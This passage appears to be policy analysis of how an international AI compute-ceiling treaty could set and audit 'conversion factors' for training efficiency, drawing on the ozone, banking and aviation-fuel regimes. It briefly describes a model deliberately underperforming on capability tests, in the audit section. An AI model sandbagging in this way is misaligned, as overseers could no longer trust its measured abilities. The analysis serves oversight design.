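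An AI conversion factor involves similar judgements, because a method's measured gain depends on the test. A government worried about cyberattacks might want the tests to focus mainly on coding, while another might give more weight to biology. More experiments would make each result more precise but would not settle which abilities matter most. If the agreement did not specify this, panel members would have to make a political choice and present it as a technical one.

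The parties could choose the tests themselves and leave the measurements to the panel. But an AI test loses its value once models master it, so the parties would have to revisit their choice much more often than climate negotiators, whose 100-year horizon does not become outdated.

### Ozone-depleting potentials

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its current text appears in *The Vienna Convention* (2025), a compilation of the ozone treaties. The protocol's annexes assign most of the chemicals an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is the ozone loss a given mass causes compared with the same mass of the refrigerant CFC-11. States report amounts in ordinary tonnes, and the treaty's secretariat multiplies these by the official ODPs to calculate each country's total.

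Article 6 requires the parties to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report. Under Article 2(9), the parties may use the assessments to change ODPs, GWPs or the permitted amounts of listed chemicals. A state must circulate its proposal through the secretariat at least six months before the meeting that considers it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed countries voting.

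Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification. It normally takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies the parties. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that adjustments to three of the annexes, adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996. Kyoto's limits for 2013–2020, by contrast, needed ratification and came into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

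The quick procedure covers only the numbers for chemicals already in the annexes. Under Article 2(10), adding a new chemical requires the slower amendment procedure, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. This works for ozone because companies rarely introduce an important new ozone-depleting chemical. In AI, however, new methods would be the main reason for changing the table, so an agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol would have to let the parties add methods through the quick procedure.

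### Official and scientific ODPs

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have used Article 2(9) to change an official ozone depleting potential (ODP) at least once. In 1995 they lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to their *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Other official values have stayed the same while the scientific estimates changed. *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a United Nations fact sheet from OzonAction, compares official values with assessments up to 2014, and Burkholder and colleagues provide figures for 2022.

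| Chemical | Official ODP | Scientific ODP | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 2022 |
| CFC-13 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2022 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 2022 |
| CFC-114 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 2022 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 2022 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 0.72 | 2014 |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 15.2 | 2014 |

Most of the official values in the table are too high, so they err on the side of protecting the ozone layer. The exception is halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, whose official value is about a third too low.

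OzonAction explains that fixed values give everyone the same standard, since scientific sources use different methods and sometimes disagree. Some agreements to fund developing countries' reductions also state their limits in ODP-weighted tonnes, so a new ODP would require recalculating those limits. Waiting can also avoid reversals. Methyl bromide's scientific value was 0.37 in 1998 (misprinted as 0.57 in that year's assessment), 0.38 in 2002, 0.51 in 2006 and 0.66 in 2010. If the parties had followed each assessment, they would have cut the official value by more than a third and then raised it again.

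The design of the limits also made many errors in the ODPs harmless. Most limits are percentages of a country's own past consumption, so if a country used only halon-1301, the same ODP applied to both the past and current figures and cancelled out. An ODP matters when a company can swap one chemical for another within a group, but not once the limit for the whole group is zero. Developed countries had to end almost all use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

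The official ozone depletion potential (ODP) did matter for HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs. From 1996, a developed country's HCFC limit was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8% of its 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by ODP. For a country that had used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs, the CFC part of the limit was 2,800 weighted tonnes. That allowed about 51,000 ordinary tonnes of HCFC-22 at the official ODP of 0.055. At the 2022 scientific value of 0.038, it would have allowed about 74,000.

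The parties changed the limits far more readily than they changed the ODPs. They lowered the CFC share in that HCFC formula from 3.1% to 2.8% in 1995, and in 1997 they brought developed countries' phase-out of methyl bromide forward from 2010 to 2005. AI negotiators could likewise lower the ceiling when factors became outdated, but this would penalise developers whose factors were still accurate. The ozone negotiators avoided much of this problem because they intended to eliminate the chemicals anyway. A staged AI agreement would let training continue, so the relative factors would still matter.

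The annexes also contain two opposite rules for uncertain values. Where scientists can give only a range of ODPs, the treaty uses the highest. The range for one group of HCFCs is 0.03 to 0.52, so the official value is 0.52. But a listed chemical with no GWP gets a default of 0 until the parties adopt a value. An AI panel could use the top of its range for each method, which would give developers a reason to supply better evidence. A default of 0 would be a serious mistake for conversion factors, because a method with that factor would count as having no effective compute.

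### How training methods differ from gases

A gas behaves the same way in every laboratory. Scientists can calculate the ODP of a chlorinated gas from four properties: the number of chlorine atoms in each molecule, the share of them it releases in the stratosphere, its lifetime and its molecular mass. Burkholder and colleagues publish the formula:

ODP = (chlorine atoms ÷ 3) × (share released ÷ CFC-11's) × (lifetime ÷ CFC-11's) × (CFC-11's molecular mass ÷ the gas's)

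The 3 is the number of chlorine atoms in CFC-11. Calculations of this kind cover 274 HCFCs, including many that nobody has observed in the atmosphere. No comparable formula predicts how much compute a training method saves. Researchers have to train models to find out, and the answer may change with scale.

Treaties can also add up emissions of different gases, and ozone scientists can fill in a table one gas at a time. A panel could not do the same for training methods, because the methods interact.

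Secrecy is probably a larger obstacle. Any laboratory can obtain a sample of CFC-12, so its manufacturer cannot make the chemical look less harmful by testing it badly. An AI developer can keep a method secret, tune its test runs poorly or change the method after the review. Fixed dates would also give developers a reason to withhold a result until just after the panel's deadline, so that they keep the old factor for a full period.

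A panel that relied on published research, as the IPCC does, could still do useful work on publicly known methods. For example, it could commission experiments to find out why published estimates for mixture-of-experts models differ so widely. It could also maintain the measurement protocol and estimate the average rate of progress across the industry. But it would have little evidence on many of the best new methods until companies published them or competitors rediscovered them.

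### Who would sit on an AI panel?

Many of the scientists who study ozone-depleting chemicals work at universities or public laboratories, so governments can find experts who don't depend on the chemical industry. In AI, much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies that an agreement would regulate, and many of their researchers own shares in them. Academics can have conflicts of interest too, if they consult for AI companies, depend on them for research funding or computing time, or hope to work for them.

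It would not be enough for panel members to withdraw only from cases that involve their employers, as panels often ask them to do. An employee of one developer could still help that developer by raising a rival's factor, which would reduce the compute the rival could use. To remove this incentive, the panel would have to exclude company employees and major shareholders from every decision about factors.

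The Montreal Protocol has separate expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, according to the UN Environment Programme. Engineers from industry have long served on the technology and economics panel because they know which substitutes work and what they cost. New estimates of ozone depletion potential come from the scientific panel's assessments. An AI agreement could divide the work similarly, with company researchers explaining methods and criticising the test design, and independent members estimating the factors.

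Other expert panels already have independence rules for their members. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, and the EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. A panel that set conversion factors could also require members to sell relevant shares and wait a year or two before joining a developer, but strict rules would shrink the pool of candidates, as they would for a secretariat.

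The conversion factor would also depend on how the panel combined its members' estimates. Suppose nine members estimate a method's gain at 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 20. The median is 4, but the one extreme estimate raises the average to 6. Under a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP, a developer using the method could use 10^25 FLOP of raw compute if the panel took the median, but only about 6.7×10^24 if it took the average. The median protects against a single biased member but not against a biased majority, so the panel would still need members from several countries and types of institution. Publishing each estimate with its reasons would make bias easier to detect, although members could not reveal everything about confidential methods.

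### Existing international panels on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. Governments commissioned it after the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from nominees of about 30 countries and several international organisations. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It appears roughly once a year, much more often than the IPCC's main assessments, and the team published two shorter updates in late 2025.

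It estimates algorithmic progress at roughly 2× to 6× a year, a range that a scientific summary can leave unresolved, but a treaty panel would have to choose one number for the official table. Over two years, that range compounds to a factor between 4 and 36. Under a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP, developers could use 10^25 raw FLOP at the low end and only about 1.1×10^24 at the high end.

The United Nations has a more formal body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel produces an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

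These rules prevent any one country or company from filling the panel, and an AI agreement could copy them. Disclosure alone would be too weak for a body whose estimates decided how much compute each developer could use, so the agreement would also need to exclude people with large financial interests. Broad membership does not guarantee political support. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, and a compute agreement would need US consent to any panel's role.

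Neither body tests training methods for a treaty or has a legal right to see companies' code. Either could help estimate a single yearly factor for everyone, since that depends mainly on industry-wide evidence. To rate a developer's unpublished method, an expert panel would need access to that developer's code and training records, as well as staff with the time and computing power to repeat its experiments.

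## Could developers report their own factors and be audited?

Developers could report factors for their own methods, and they have the best evidence about them. But banks have worked under a similar system for decades, and several studies found that they underestimated their risks when a low estimate saved them money. An AI agreement that relied on self-reporting would need a minimum factor for known methods, a high default for new ones, and auditors who could repeat a developer's experiments.

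### Evidence that only developers have

Before a large training run, a developer trains many smaller models to choose its methods and predict how the large one will perform. The records of these trials contain most of the data needed to calculate a conversion factor, because they show how much compute each recipe needed to reach a given result. A developer that had already trained a model worth 10^25 effective FLOP would have to extrapolate only fourfold to reach a ceiling of 4×10^25, while a secretariat that ran its own small tests would have to extrapolate about 400-fold.

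Self-reporting would also require little extra testing, since developers run most of these trials anyway. They could file a factor for each new recipe without waiting for a review date, and their code could stay on their own machines. Each developer would measure its recipe under the official protocol and submit the result with its evidence before the main run. An auditor would then accept the factor, correct it or apply the default.

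Developers gain from low factors, and they could understate them in small steps that would not look suspicious on their own. Companies usually compare a new recipe with their own previous one, so they might calculate its factor by multiplying the gains from several generations. If a developer understated each of five gains by 10%, its final factor would be 41% too low, and it could use 1.7 times the intended compute.

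### Effective compute in company safety policies

Two leading developers have used effective compute in their safety rules to decide when a model needed new tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective May 2025, required a full assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model qualified if it had at least 4× the effective compute of that earlier model, measured with automated tests in risky fields.

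The policy's glossary describes effective compute as a metric based on scaling trends that accounts for both FLOP and algorithmic improvements. Under the more exact definition in a footnote, an increase of K means that performance has improved as much as it would have if the company had trained the baseline model with K times as much compute.

Under this definition, Anthropic could determine effective compute from test results, without a separate conversion factor. A model would reach the trigger if it were trained with 4× the FLOP and unchanged methods, or with 2× the FLOP and methods twice as efficient. A treaty would need to separate raw compute from efficiency, because a developer has to know before a run how much raw compute it may use.

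Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during initial training, on a weighted mix of material such as code and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It had no metric for improvements from later fine-tuning and better prompting, so it required an assessment whenever six months' worth had accumulated.

In the same policy, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the industry's effective compute grew 4.2× a year from more compute in frontier training runs, 2.8× from better algorithms, and 3× from post-training, which multiply to about 35× a year. The post-training figure was an informal guess. Without it, growth was about 12× a year, and a developer growing at that rate would reach a 4× trigger roughly every seven months.

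A developer's conversion factor also depends on what it may leave out. In these figures, efficiency improved by 2.8× a year if only algorithms count, but by 8.4× if post-training counts too. After one year, a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP would allow 1.4×10^25 raw FLOP on the narrower definition and 4.8×10^24 on the broader one. A developer who could choose the definition could therefore use about three times as much raw compute without falsifying anything.

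Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July 2026, no longer has the 4× trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The term "effective scaleup" appears only in a footnote that explains what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grew 3× in a year, the effective scaleup would be 9×. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and the effective scaleup would be 81×. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's list of changes that the threshold based on this idea has been difficult to define in practice.

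OpenAI made a similar change. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute rose more than 2× or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this commitment with a judgment about capability. It covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards do not address, and an internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The framework also notes that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before, which would have made a trigger based on training less reliable.

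| Policy | What led to a new assessment or report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2× in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4× in effective compute, or six months' worth of post-training improvements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable model |

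OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds, including compute thresholds where the law uses them. Its Preparedness Framework does not. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

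Both companies tried using effective compute to decide when to run tests, so an error only meant that a test came too early or too late. Both then switched to dates or judgments about capability.

Outsiders had little opportunity to check the figures. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for a yearly third-party review, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the newer Risk Reports but object that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

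Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because the old version discouraged a company from declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, since the company would then have to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause. Anthropic had written those rules for itself and could change them, so a binding ceiling would create a stronger incentive of the same kind.

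### OpenAI's published prediction errors

A more recent proposal would have developers report a measurement instead of a factor. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing developers by how well their models predict text, and published some of OpenAI's internal results, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity and cross-entropy loss both express this prediction error. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that GPT-4's loss was around 0.91 and that OpenAI has since trained models with losses below 0.8.

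Pachocki suggests that companies could agree not to go beyond a certain level until their ability to understand and monitor models reached a set milestone. Abu-Fadel points out that the proposal does not specify the level, the milestone, or who would check compliance. No other laboratory had agreed to adopt the measure.

Such reports could supply part of a conversion factor. Suppose the baseline method would need 4×10^25 FLOP to reach a loss of 0.8, and a developer reached it with 5×10^24. The developer's factor would be 8. To calculate it, an agency would need the loss, the developer's raw compute, and the baseline's scaling curve. Developers would also have to measure loss on the same text and in the same units, since the result depends on both.

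Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. OpenAI's decision to publish suggests that companies might accept some disclosure. However, it published the figures when a low loss was good publicity. Under a ceiling on effective compute, a low loss would raise the developer's factor, so the developer might instead report results from an unfinished version of the model.

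### Banks that calculate their own risk weights

Banking has the longest record of regulated companies setting their own official multipliers. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly its shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, sets the basic minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets. To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the amount of each loan by a risk weight and adds up the results. A €100 million loan requires €8 million of capital if its weight is 100%, and €4 million if its weight is 50%.

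Under the first Basel standard, in 1988, every loan to an ordinary company had a risk weight of 100%, whether the company was strong or close to failure. Banks therefore had little regulatory reason to prefer safe borrowers. From 1996 the Basel Committee allowed banks to use their own models for trading risk, and the Basel II standard of 2004 extended this to loans. Banks without approved models use a standard table of risk weights. Banks with approved models estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and some also estimate how much they would lose. A formula in the standard turns these estimates into a risk weight. National supervisors must approve each model and can withdraw their approval.

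The formula gives a typical unsecured company loan a weight of about 92% if the borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, and about 70% if the chance is 0.5%. A bank that halves its estimate from 1% to 0.5% therefore needs about a quarter less capital for the loan. An AI developer would gain more from the same understatement, because halving a conversion factor doubles the raw compute the developer may use.

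In 2013 the Basel Committee tested how consistently banks used this freedom. In one exercise, it gave large banks the same hypothetical trading portfolio. Their models produced capital requirements ranging from about €13 million to €34 million. In another exercise, 32 banks estimated the risk of loans to the same borrowers. The Committee calculated that differences between their methods could move a bank's reported capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. For 22 of the banks, the effect was less than one point.

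The banks in the loan exercise largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. AI developers might likewise agree that one training method is more efficient than another and still report very different factors. An agreement would need the actual value of each factor, since a ranking of methods does not determine how many FLOP a developer may use.

Honest modellers can disagree, so variation alone does not show that banks were cheating. The clearest evidence of bias in banks' own estimates of lending risk comes from Germany, where banks began moving their loan portfolios to internal models in stages in 2007. The same bank therefore had some loans under its own model and others under the standard table. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares the two groups and finds that actual default rates on the modelled loans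 were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted. The modelled loans also defaulted more often than those under the standard table, yet had lower risk weights.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig also found that banks charged higher interest on the modelled loans. This suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it, but reported less of it to their supervisors. If a bank predicts a default rate of 1% and the true rate is 2%, the loan gets a weight of 92% when it should get about 115%.

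Banks report a daily "value at risk" for their trading, a loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.6 times a quarter. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often large banks' losses exceeded their own figures. Banks had substantially more of these breaches in the quarter after their capital fell. Honest errors would not normally depend on how much a bank needed to save capital. The underreporting was also worse when the financial system as a whole was under stress, which is when accurate figures matter most.

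The equivalent in AI would be a developer close to the limit whose rival is about to release a better model. An auditor could learn from comparing a company's reports from before and after it reached the limit.

Closer supervision can reduce the bias. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank conducted 200 on-site investigations of internal models that supervisors had already approved at 65 large banks. Its inspectors recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings, and the corrections raised the risk-weighted assets covered by these models by about 12%, or €275 billion. The review took five years and a large staff, and frontier training methods can change several times in that period.

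### The 72.5% floor

In December 2017, the Basel Committee limited how much a bank can gain from its own models. A bank must calculate its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard table. If the first total is less than 72.5% of the second, the bank must use 72.5% of the second. The Committee's timetable phases in this rule, called the output floor, by 2028, while the EU's runs until 2030.

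In an AI agreement, the same rule would give a minimum conversion factor:

Official factor = the developer's audited factor or 0.725 × the standard factor, whichever is higher

Suppose that the standard table gives a recipe a factor of 8. The minimum is then 5.8, and a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP has these results:

| Factor the developer reports | Official factor | Raw FLOP allowed |
|---|---|---|
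| 8 | 8 | 5.0×10^24 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.7×10^24 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 6.9×10^24 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 6.9×10^24 |

A developer could gain at most 38% more raw compute by reporting a low factor, no matter how badly the audit went. If the standard factor was correct, the largest lawful run would amount to about 5.5×10^25 effective FLOP. Developers would also have no reason to report a factor below 5.8.

The floor still requires an official table, so the parties would still have to rate methods. A developer could also underreport any gain that the table understates. If the true gain is 16 and the standard factor is 8, a developer that reports 8 will pass the test and have twice the intended compute. The floor would also penalise an honest developer whose version of the recipe had a true gain of 4, limiting it to 6.9×10^24 raw FLOP instead of 10^25.

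Published estimates for a single technique can differ several-fold, so Basel's 72.5% floor may be too strict for AI. A 50% floor would leave more room for real differences between developers, but it would let a dishonest developer double its compute. The Basel floor can be fairly high because it applies to a bank's total, where errors on individual loans partly cancel out. A compute ceiling applies to one run at a time, so a developer's errors would not average out in the same way.

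The Committee also stopped banks from modelling some risks. Banks must now use standard weights for most shareholdings, for example, and a standard method for losses from fraud and failed systems. An AI agreement could similarly require official values for methods that are especially difficult to measure, such as distillation and post-training, while developers could report their own factors for their architectures. However, using separate values for techniques that affect each other would bring back the problem of how to combine them.

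### Default and certified values for aviation fuel

The standard table would have no entry for a new training method. The parties could still apply a floor to the default factor, but this would be harsh. With a default of 20, the minimum would be 14.5, even if an audit had confirmed a gain of 4. The parties could instead let a certified value replace the default completely, as it does for much of an aviation fuel's official value.

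The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) requires airlines to offset part of the growth in their emissions from international flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted it in 2016. An airline can reduce what it owes by using cleaner fuel, and the reduction depends on the fuel's life-cycle emissions, from growing or collecting the raw material to burning the fuel:

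Emissions reduction = 3.16 × tonnes of fuel × (1 − life-cycle value ÷ 89)

Burning a tonne of jet fuel emits 3.16 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Ordinary jet fuel has a life-cycle value of 89 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. ICAO publishes a default life-cycle value for each combination of raw material, production process and, for some crops, region. Fuel made from used cooking oil by the most common process has a default of 13.9 grams per megajoule, so 1,000 tonnes of it reduce an airline's emissions by about 2,670 tonnes.

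A producer that believes its fuel is cleaner can calculate its own value with ICAO's method. It must then get certified under a scheme ICAO has approved, and auditors check its records of materials, energy and transport. If they confirm a value of 10, the same 1,000 tonnes of fuel count for about 2,800 tonnes.

Producers cannot replace every part of the default. Growing crops for fuel can push food production onto new land, which releases carbon far from the producer's fields. No single producer can measure this effect, so ICAO estimates it with economic models and adds it as a fixed amount, unless the producer meets conditions for low-risk land use. For one kind of palm-oil fuel, the addition is about half of the default. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise set an official value wherever a developer's records would not be enough to calculate one.

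Because certification is voluntary, it also creates a selection problem. Producers with clean processes have a reason to certify their own values, while those with dirty ones can keep the default. Suppose three versions of an AI method have true gains of 4, 8 and 12, and the default factor is 8. The first developer will prove its factor of 4, the second gains nothing from an audit, and the third will keep the default and use 50% more compute than intended. A default of 12 would remove that advantage. The default should therefore be close to the highest plausible gain for a method, not the average.

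The scheme also depends on producers using the correct category. European authorities have investigated suspicions that traders sold fresh palm oil as used cooking oil, which has a much lower official value. AI developers could describe a new technique as a variant of an old one with a low factor. Fuel auditors can at least compare a supplier's sales with the amount of waste oil its sources could plausibly produce, but an AI auditor would have to read the training code.

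A fuel's emissions are also easier to verify than a training method's efficiency. Auditors can use meters and invoices to check how much gas and electricity a refinery used, but a conversion factor depends on a comparison with a baseline training run that never took place.

### What an audit would check

An auditor would start with the trials the developer did not submit. The software that assigns work to chips records every job, so the auditor could add up the compute the developer used for experiments and compare it with the compute used in the submitted trials. Suppose a developer used 5×10^23 FLOP on experiments in the six months before it reported a factor, but the trials it submitted account for only 5×10^22. The auditor could ask about the other 90% and examine a random sample of it. If those trials included better-tuned versions of the same recipe, the reported factor would be too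 low.

Planning documents might be even more useful. A company that is about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will forecast the result as accurately as it can. If its managers approved a run of 5×10^24 FLOP because they expected it to match a baseline run of 4×10^25, they believed the factor was 8. Basel's use test similarly requires banks to rely on their reported risk estimates when they make lending decisions. The interest rates in the German study show why it is worth comparing the estimates a company reports with the ones it acts on.

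The auditor could also repeat some of the trials. A trial of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000 at MIRI's estimate, so an auditor could afford dozens. If a developer had falsified one in five of its results, an auditor who repeated ten at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one falsified result. The auditor, not the developer, would have to choose which trials to repeat, and should run them on machines the developer did not control.

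However, most understatements would not involve false results. A developer could deliberately tune a recipe badly and report real trials of it, and an auditor who repeated those trials would get the same poor results. To detect this, the auditor would have to tune the recipe better than the developer had. If the auditor achieved a gain of 6 after the developer had reported 4, that would prove the reported factor was too low. But if the auditor also got 4, that would not prove the factor was high enough, because the developer might still know of a setting that would give 8.

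OpenAI recognises the same limitation in its tests for dangerous abilities. Its 2025 framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. If OpenAI discovers that a model is deliberately underperforming, the framework calls for a better testing method or a cautious upper estimate. An auditor of conversion factors could likewise add a margin to the measured gain whenever the developer had done suspiciously little tuning.

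Auditors could interview researchers to learn things that aren't in the logs, such as which techniques their company values most and whether anyone asked them to run a weak comparison. An auditor could interview several researchers separately and ask each to estimate the factor before seeing the official submission. The agreement would need to protect employees who report that a factor is false. Anthropic already uses its staff as a check on its Risk Reports. It must show the complete text to at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns if the public version is misleading, and it accepts anonymous reports of violations. A developer could give its researchers the same access to its efficiency reports.

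An auditor who worked with several developers could compare their reports. Plosser and Santos (2018) made a similar comparison in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, using large loans shared by several banks, each of which estimated the same borrower's risk. They found that banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. If two developers reported factors of 7 and 8 for similar mixture-of-experts recipes and a third reported 3, the auditor could examine the third report more closely. But all three would benefit from low factors for their own methods, so agreement among them would not show that the factors were correct. The auditor also couldn't make this comparison for a method that only one company used.

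After the main run, the auditor could compare the finished model's performance with the developer's prediction. If a developer reported a factor of 4 for a run of 10^25 raw FLOP, the model should perform like a baseline model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP. If it performs like one trained with 8×10^25 FLOP, the factor should have been 8.

Regulators have tested banks' trading models in this way since the 1990s. Under the original rules, they set a bank's capital requirement by multiplying its reported value at risk by at least 3. The multiplier rose if the bank's trading losses exceeded that reported value on five or more of the previous 250 trading days, and reached 4 if they did so on ten or more. An AI agreement could similarly raise a developer's next factor by up to a third if its models repeatedly performed better than it had predicted.

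The AI version of this test would be much weaker. A bank produces about 250 results a year, while a developer might complete one or two runs near the ceiling. One surprisingly good model might result from dishonesty, luck or an improvement the developer made during training. By the time the auditor had enough cases to tell these apart, the developer would have trained several models above the intended limit. A penalty on the next run would deter a developer only if it expected that run to matter as much as the current one.

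### Who would choose and pay the auditor?

A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one or replace a strict one. Aviation fuel producers pay the firms that certify them, and AI developers would probably do the same unless an agreement forbade it. The treaty's secretariat could prevent developers from choosing their auditors by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the auditors itself, for a fixed term that the developer could not shorten.

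Anthropic has independence rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees some of its decisions, must approve them.

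These reviewers see the whole report, except what Anthropic must legally withhold, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But a review is required only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that can automate much of AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Reviewers may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A treaty auditor would need permission to give that kind of information to the secretariat, because nobody could check a conversion factor without it.

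National governments could weaken the audits too. In banking, the supervisor in a bank's home country leads the approval of the bank's models, and may not want to put domestic banks at a disadvantage. AI auditors who answered only to the developer's government would face the same pressure, so other parties to the agreement would probably want the right to send their own experts or repeat a sample of the audits.

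### Outside access in December 2026

By December 2026, outside assessors had more access to leading AI companies than ever before. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

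A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They are to evaluate how well OpenAI's models are aligned with human intentions and how well its safeguards and monitoring systems work. The arrangements include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, a process for resolving disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

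In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These promises follow from voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in September.

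None of these arrangements was designed to rate training efficiency. An assessor can test whether a model is dangerous without seeing the trial records and training code that a conversion factor depends on. METR's staff already work inside Anthropic, so they might be well placed to check factors if the company agreed to extend their work.

Companies might also accept a requirement to file the evidence before a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation could include a conversion factor and the trials that support it. OpenAI was still working on a framework for such documents, and its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehavior.

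The existing arrangements are also agreements with American companies, and the assessors have no duty to report to other governments. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to accept a factor for the other country's developers from auditors those developers had chosen. A treaty would have to give auditors a legal right of access in every member state and specify who could overrule them.

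## Who would have the final vote on a factor?

Member states would probably keep the final vote on conversion factors, whoever did the measuring. Agreement would be hard to reach, because the same revision could halve one state's permitted compute and leave another's unchanged. The factor that applied while the states disagreed would therefore matter a great deal.

### Estimating a factor and adopting it

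Estimating a factor means finding out how much compute a method saves, and adopting it makes that number binding. Governments often leave estimates to experts, but they have rarely let the same experts decide which number binds them. Both the climate treaty and MIRI's draft leave adoption to governments.

Finke recommends a similar division for the conditions under which a compute ceiling would rise. A new organisation would propose the conditions during the agreement's first five years, and the conditions would apply only if the parties accepted them. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke expects governments to differ in how much they fear AI, so an organisation that decided alone might be too strict for some and too lax for others. Governments might also see giving it that power as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to join.

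Finke suggests that, as a fallback, the consent of a chosen subset of the parties could be enough. For conversion factors, that subset would presumably include the states with leading developers, and those states also have the most to gain from an incorrect factor.

The IAEA sets its own figure for plutonium, but inspectors use that figure to guide their work, and it does not limit how much plutonium a state may own. A conversion factor would directly limit what a state's developers could do, so governments would probably want more control over it.

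### How a revision affects two states

Suppose the step ceiling is 4×10^25 effective FLOP. State A has many chips but older methods, with an official factor of 2. Its developers may use up to 2×10^25 raw FLOP in one run, which is the most its chips can deliver. State B has half as many chips but better methods, with an official factor of 4. Its limit is 10^25 raw FLOP, which is also the most its chips can deliver.

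New tests then show that B's methods have a true gain of 8. If the parties correct the factor, B's limit falls to 5×10^24 raw FLOP and A's stays the same. This gives A an incentive to vote for the correction and B an incentive to vote against it.

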